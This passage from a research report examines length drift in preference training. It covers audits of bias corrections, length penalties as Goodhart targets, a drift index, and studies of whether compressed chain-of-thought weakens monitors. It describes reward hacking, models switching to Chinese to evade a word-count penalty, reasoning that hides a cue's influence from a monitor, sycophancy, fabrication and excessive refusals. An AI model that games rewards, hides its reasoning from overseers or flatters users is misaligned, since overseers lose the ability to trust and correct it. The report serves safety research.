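Now suppose that a developer uses this reward to train four different starting models. The audit set and the reward models are the same each time, so every audit score is the same too. The starting models differ only in how the features vary together in their outputs. As with length drift under a KL penalty, the effect on each feature depends on a covariance. Removing length from the reward changes the average of feature $j$ by

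$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L,\phi_j)}{\beta},$$

where $L$ is length and $\phi_j$ is the feature. With $\beta=1$, and 0.1 as the small positive correlation that the proof needs in the third case, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
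| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The change in length does not distinguish these outcomes either. In all four cases, the correction lowers average length by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. W1 between the outputs with and without the correction is therefore 1 in every case, and a developer who looked only at length would see four equally successful corrections.

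In the harmful case, confidence falls, which counts as substitution because the taxonomy includes any change in another spurious feature. Confidence would instead rise, as in the GRPO experiment, if the starting model's shorter responses tended to be more confident. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, quality would still fall by 0.1, and the proof would still hold.

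The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective and that each prompt gets a single response. Rewards and features must be bounded, so the proof cuts off the extremes of its normal distributions. No feature may be a linear combination of the others, and each must be able to change while the others stay fixed. Real text sometimes breaks that last condition, as when a response is too short to contain many exclamation marks.

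The audit set must also differ from the starting model's own outputs. A developer who audits those outputs and knows $\beta$ can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and estimate the outcome without training. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

The theorem shows that audits can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and others (2025), who trained ten reward models and treated each in turn as the true reward for testing the others. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n and 0.61 with results from PPO. A fixed test set is therefore still informative, but it's a poor basis for certifying that a correction worked.

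### What a convincing test would report

Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough to confirm a successful mitigation. The true reward fell in at least one setting in five of them, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another twelve measured an improvement on the outputs that training or selection produced, but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the true reward on such outputs. These gaps leave the outcome unknown, but they don't show that the methods failed.

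One of the retests used a statistical correction that removes the overall relationship between reward and length. The corrected reward models chose among 64 responses to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate of their choices against the uncorrected models' choices was significantly below 50% for two of the five reward models and significantly above 50% for two others. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

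The proposed remedy is to measure several features of the optimised model's outputs. A developer runs best-of-n or a short round of training with the original reward and again with the corrected one, using at least two starting models. The report should give the changes in true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It should also give the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because halving the scale of the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

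A second theorem in the paper shows that these measurements are enough to classify a correction. This is nearly true by definition, because the taxonomy is made up of the same quantities. The difficult parts are measuring true quality and deciding which features to track. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a good result rules out substitution only among the features measured.

They also acknowledge that their method tracks averages and can miss a change that doesn't affect the average. Computing W1 on stated confidence would detect such a change, as it does for length.

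### When length becomes a training target

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Length drift is informative only while length can change along with whatever else training is changing, so penalizing it can remove the warning without fixing the underlying problem.

The three-feature example can show this with different numbers. Suppose length correlates at −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality in the starting model's outputs, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The table gives the changes from the starting model, in standard deviations, for $\beta=1$.

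| Reward | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence + quality | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| The same, with a length penalty of 0.8 | 0 | +0.9 | +1.06 |

This penalty makes the length distribution identical to the starting model's, so every distance in this report would be zero. Yet confidence rises almost twice as much as without the penalty, and quality improves less.

A model can also satisfy a length penalty in a way its developers did not intend. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which MacDermott and others penalised the number of words in a model's reasoning. Some models learned to reason in Chinese, probably because Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces would count very few.

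Discarding every checkpoint that sets off the alarm has a similar but weaker effect. In the example with 200 checkpoints, the two remaining problems are the ones the alarm missed. If each new round of training starts from a surviving checkpoint, the developer gradually selects for failures that don't change length. A developer who wants to keep length as an alarm should therefore keep it out of both the reward and the choice of checkpoints.

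### Length within a wider drift index

Combining length with other signals should make an alarm less sensitive to harmless changes in length. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. The index has four components:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Semantic (changes in meaning) | 0.38 |
| Distributional (changes in statistical properties) | 0.29 |
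| Structural (changes in format and organisation) | 0.21 |
| Lexical (changes in vocabulary) | 0.12 |

A change in length would most likely show up in the structural or distributional component. Revision stops when the index exceeds a calibrated threshold of 0.44. If the index is a weighted average of components that each run from 0 to 1, no component can reach the threshold alone, and a large change in structure would add at most 0.21. This reduces false alarms from length, but the index could miss a failure whose only clear sign is a change in length.

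Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 63 tasks in each of coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of revision. The average index was 0.32 for coding, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. Separate checks found no violations of the task rules in coding or mathematics, but 170 in truthfulness, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. The average index was almost the same whether a category had many violations or none, so the separate checks were more informative.

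The evidence for the index is weak. Its weights come from 54 observations on 18 tasks, and the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

### Does shorter reasoning give monitors less to read?

Developers can use a second model, called a monitor, to check a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. Training the model to reason briefly could remove those signs.

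*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested eight ways of changing how Qwen3-4B reasons, four of which aim to save tokens. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) Average output length correlated with accuracy (0.78), resistance to misleading hints (0.73) and switching to the wrong answer in a hint (−0.53). The paper warns that enforced brevity may make models less transparent. But with only eight methods, a correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.71, so the −0.53 is not. The two hint correlations also concern how often hints misled the model, not whether a monitor could detect their influence.

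To test detection directly, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three methods for shortening reasoning. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises responses that are longer or shorter. A group length penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

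They then added a cue that could sway the answer, such as evidence of the user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong diagnosis. A monitor read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. Its score combines how often it detected a real influence with how often it correctly found none.

Shorter reasoning barely affected the detection of sycophancy. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter, because the reasoning still mentioned the user's views. The misleading medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models with L1's 512-token target had drops of more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

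The cue disappeared from some of the shortened reasoning. With the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreement with a medical argument, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

For the medical cues, length relative to the original model's predicted the fall in the monitoring score better than absolute length did. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but its monitoring score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Across all settings, the correlation between the degree of compression and the fall in the score was 0.68. This is some of the best evidence for length drift as a safety indicator, because comparing length with a reference adds information the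 raw token count lacks.

Length was a weaker guide to faithfulness, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured by how well the reasoning helped other models predict answers to similar questions. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the predictors' accuracy without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ their accuracy with it, the measure is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

An increase from 70% to 80%, for example, gives a faithfulness score of 33%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (0.46). Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers that matched the most common one. For Olmo3-7B with the 1,000-token target, consistency on diabetes predictions fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model's reasoning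 still named blood glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

Other studies of length penalties have mixed results on monitoring. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and others found no consistent effect, while Kaufmann and others (2026) predicted that such penalties would make monitoring harder and confirmed this in simple artificial tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not themselves test complex tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

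### What to report beside length

Correctness matters most, and multiple-choice tests are not enough to measure it. In the GRPO experiment, MMLU accuracy stayed level while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, so a report should include questions the model must answer in its own words. A developer who already samples several responses per prompt to measure length can use the same responses to check whether the answers have become less consistent.

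Average confidence rose by only 4 points in that experiment, so confidence needs to be compared with accuracy. Asking the model for a probability with each answer also lets evaluators report calibration error and AUROC.

The refusal rate can distinguish a model that declines more requests from one that gives shorter answers. It would also have measured the excessive caution that Miao and others showed only through examples.

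Sycophantic responses can be shorter than others, so an alarm for verbosity would miss them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models had to choose between two verdicts instead, siding with the poster had no reliable link with length. A more direct test of sycophancy is to ask "are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it. By that measure, the length penalty in the GRPO experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy.

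All of these measures, including length, should be broken down by prompt type and compared with a noise floor, as in Kaplan's work on disposition drift. Averages across types can hide large changes in opposite directions. For example, when L1 shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the model's faithfulness score rose by about 20 points on predictions about bank customers, although across all the models faithfulness fell most on diabetes predictions.
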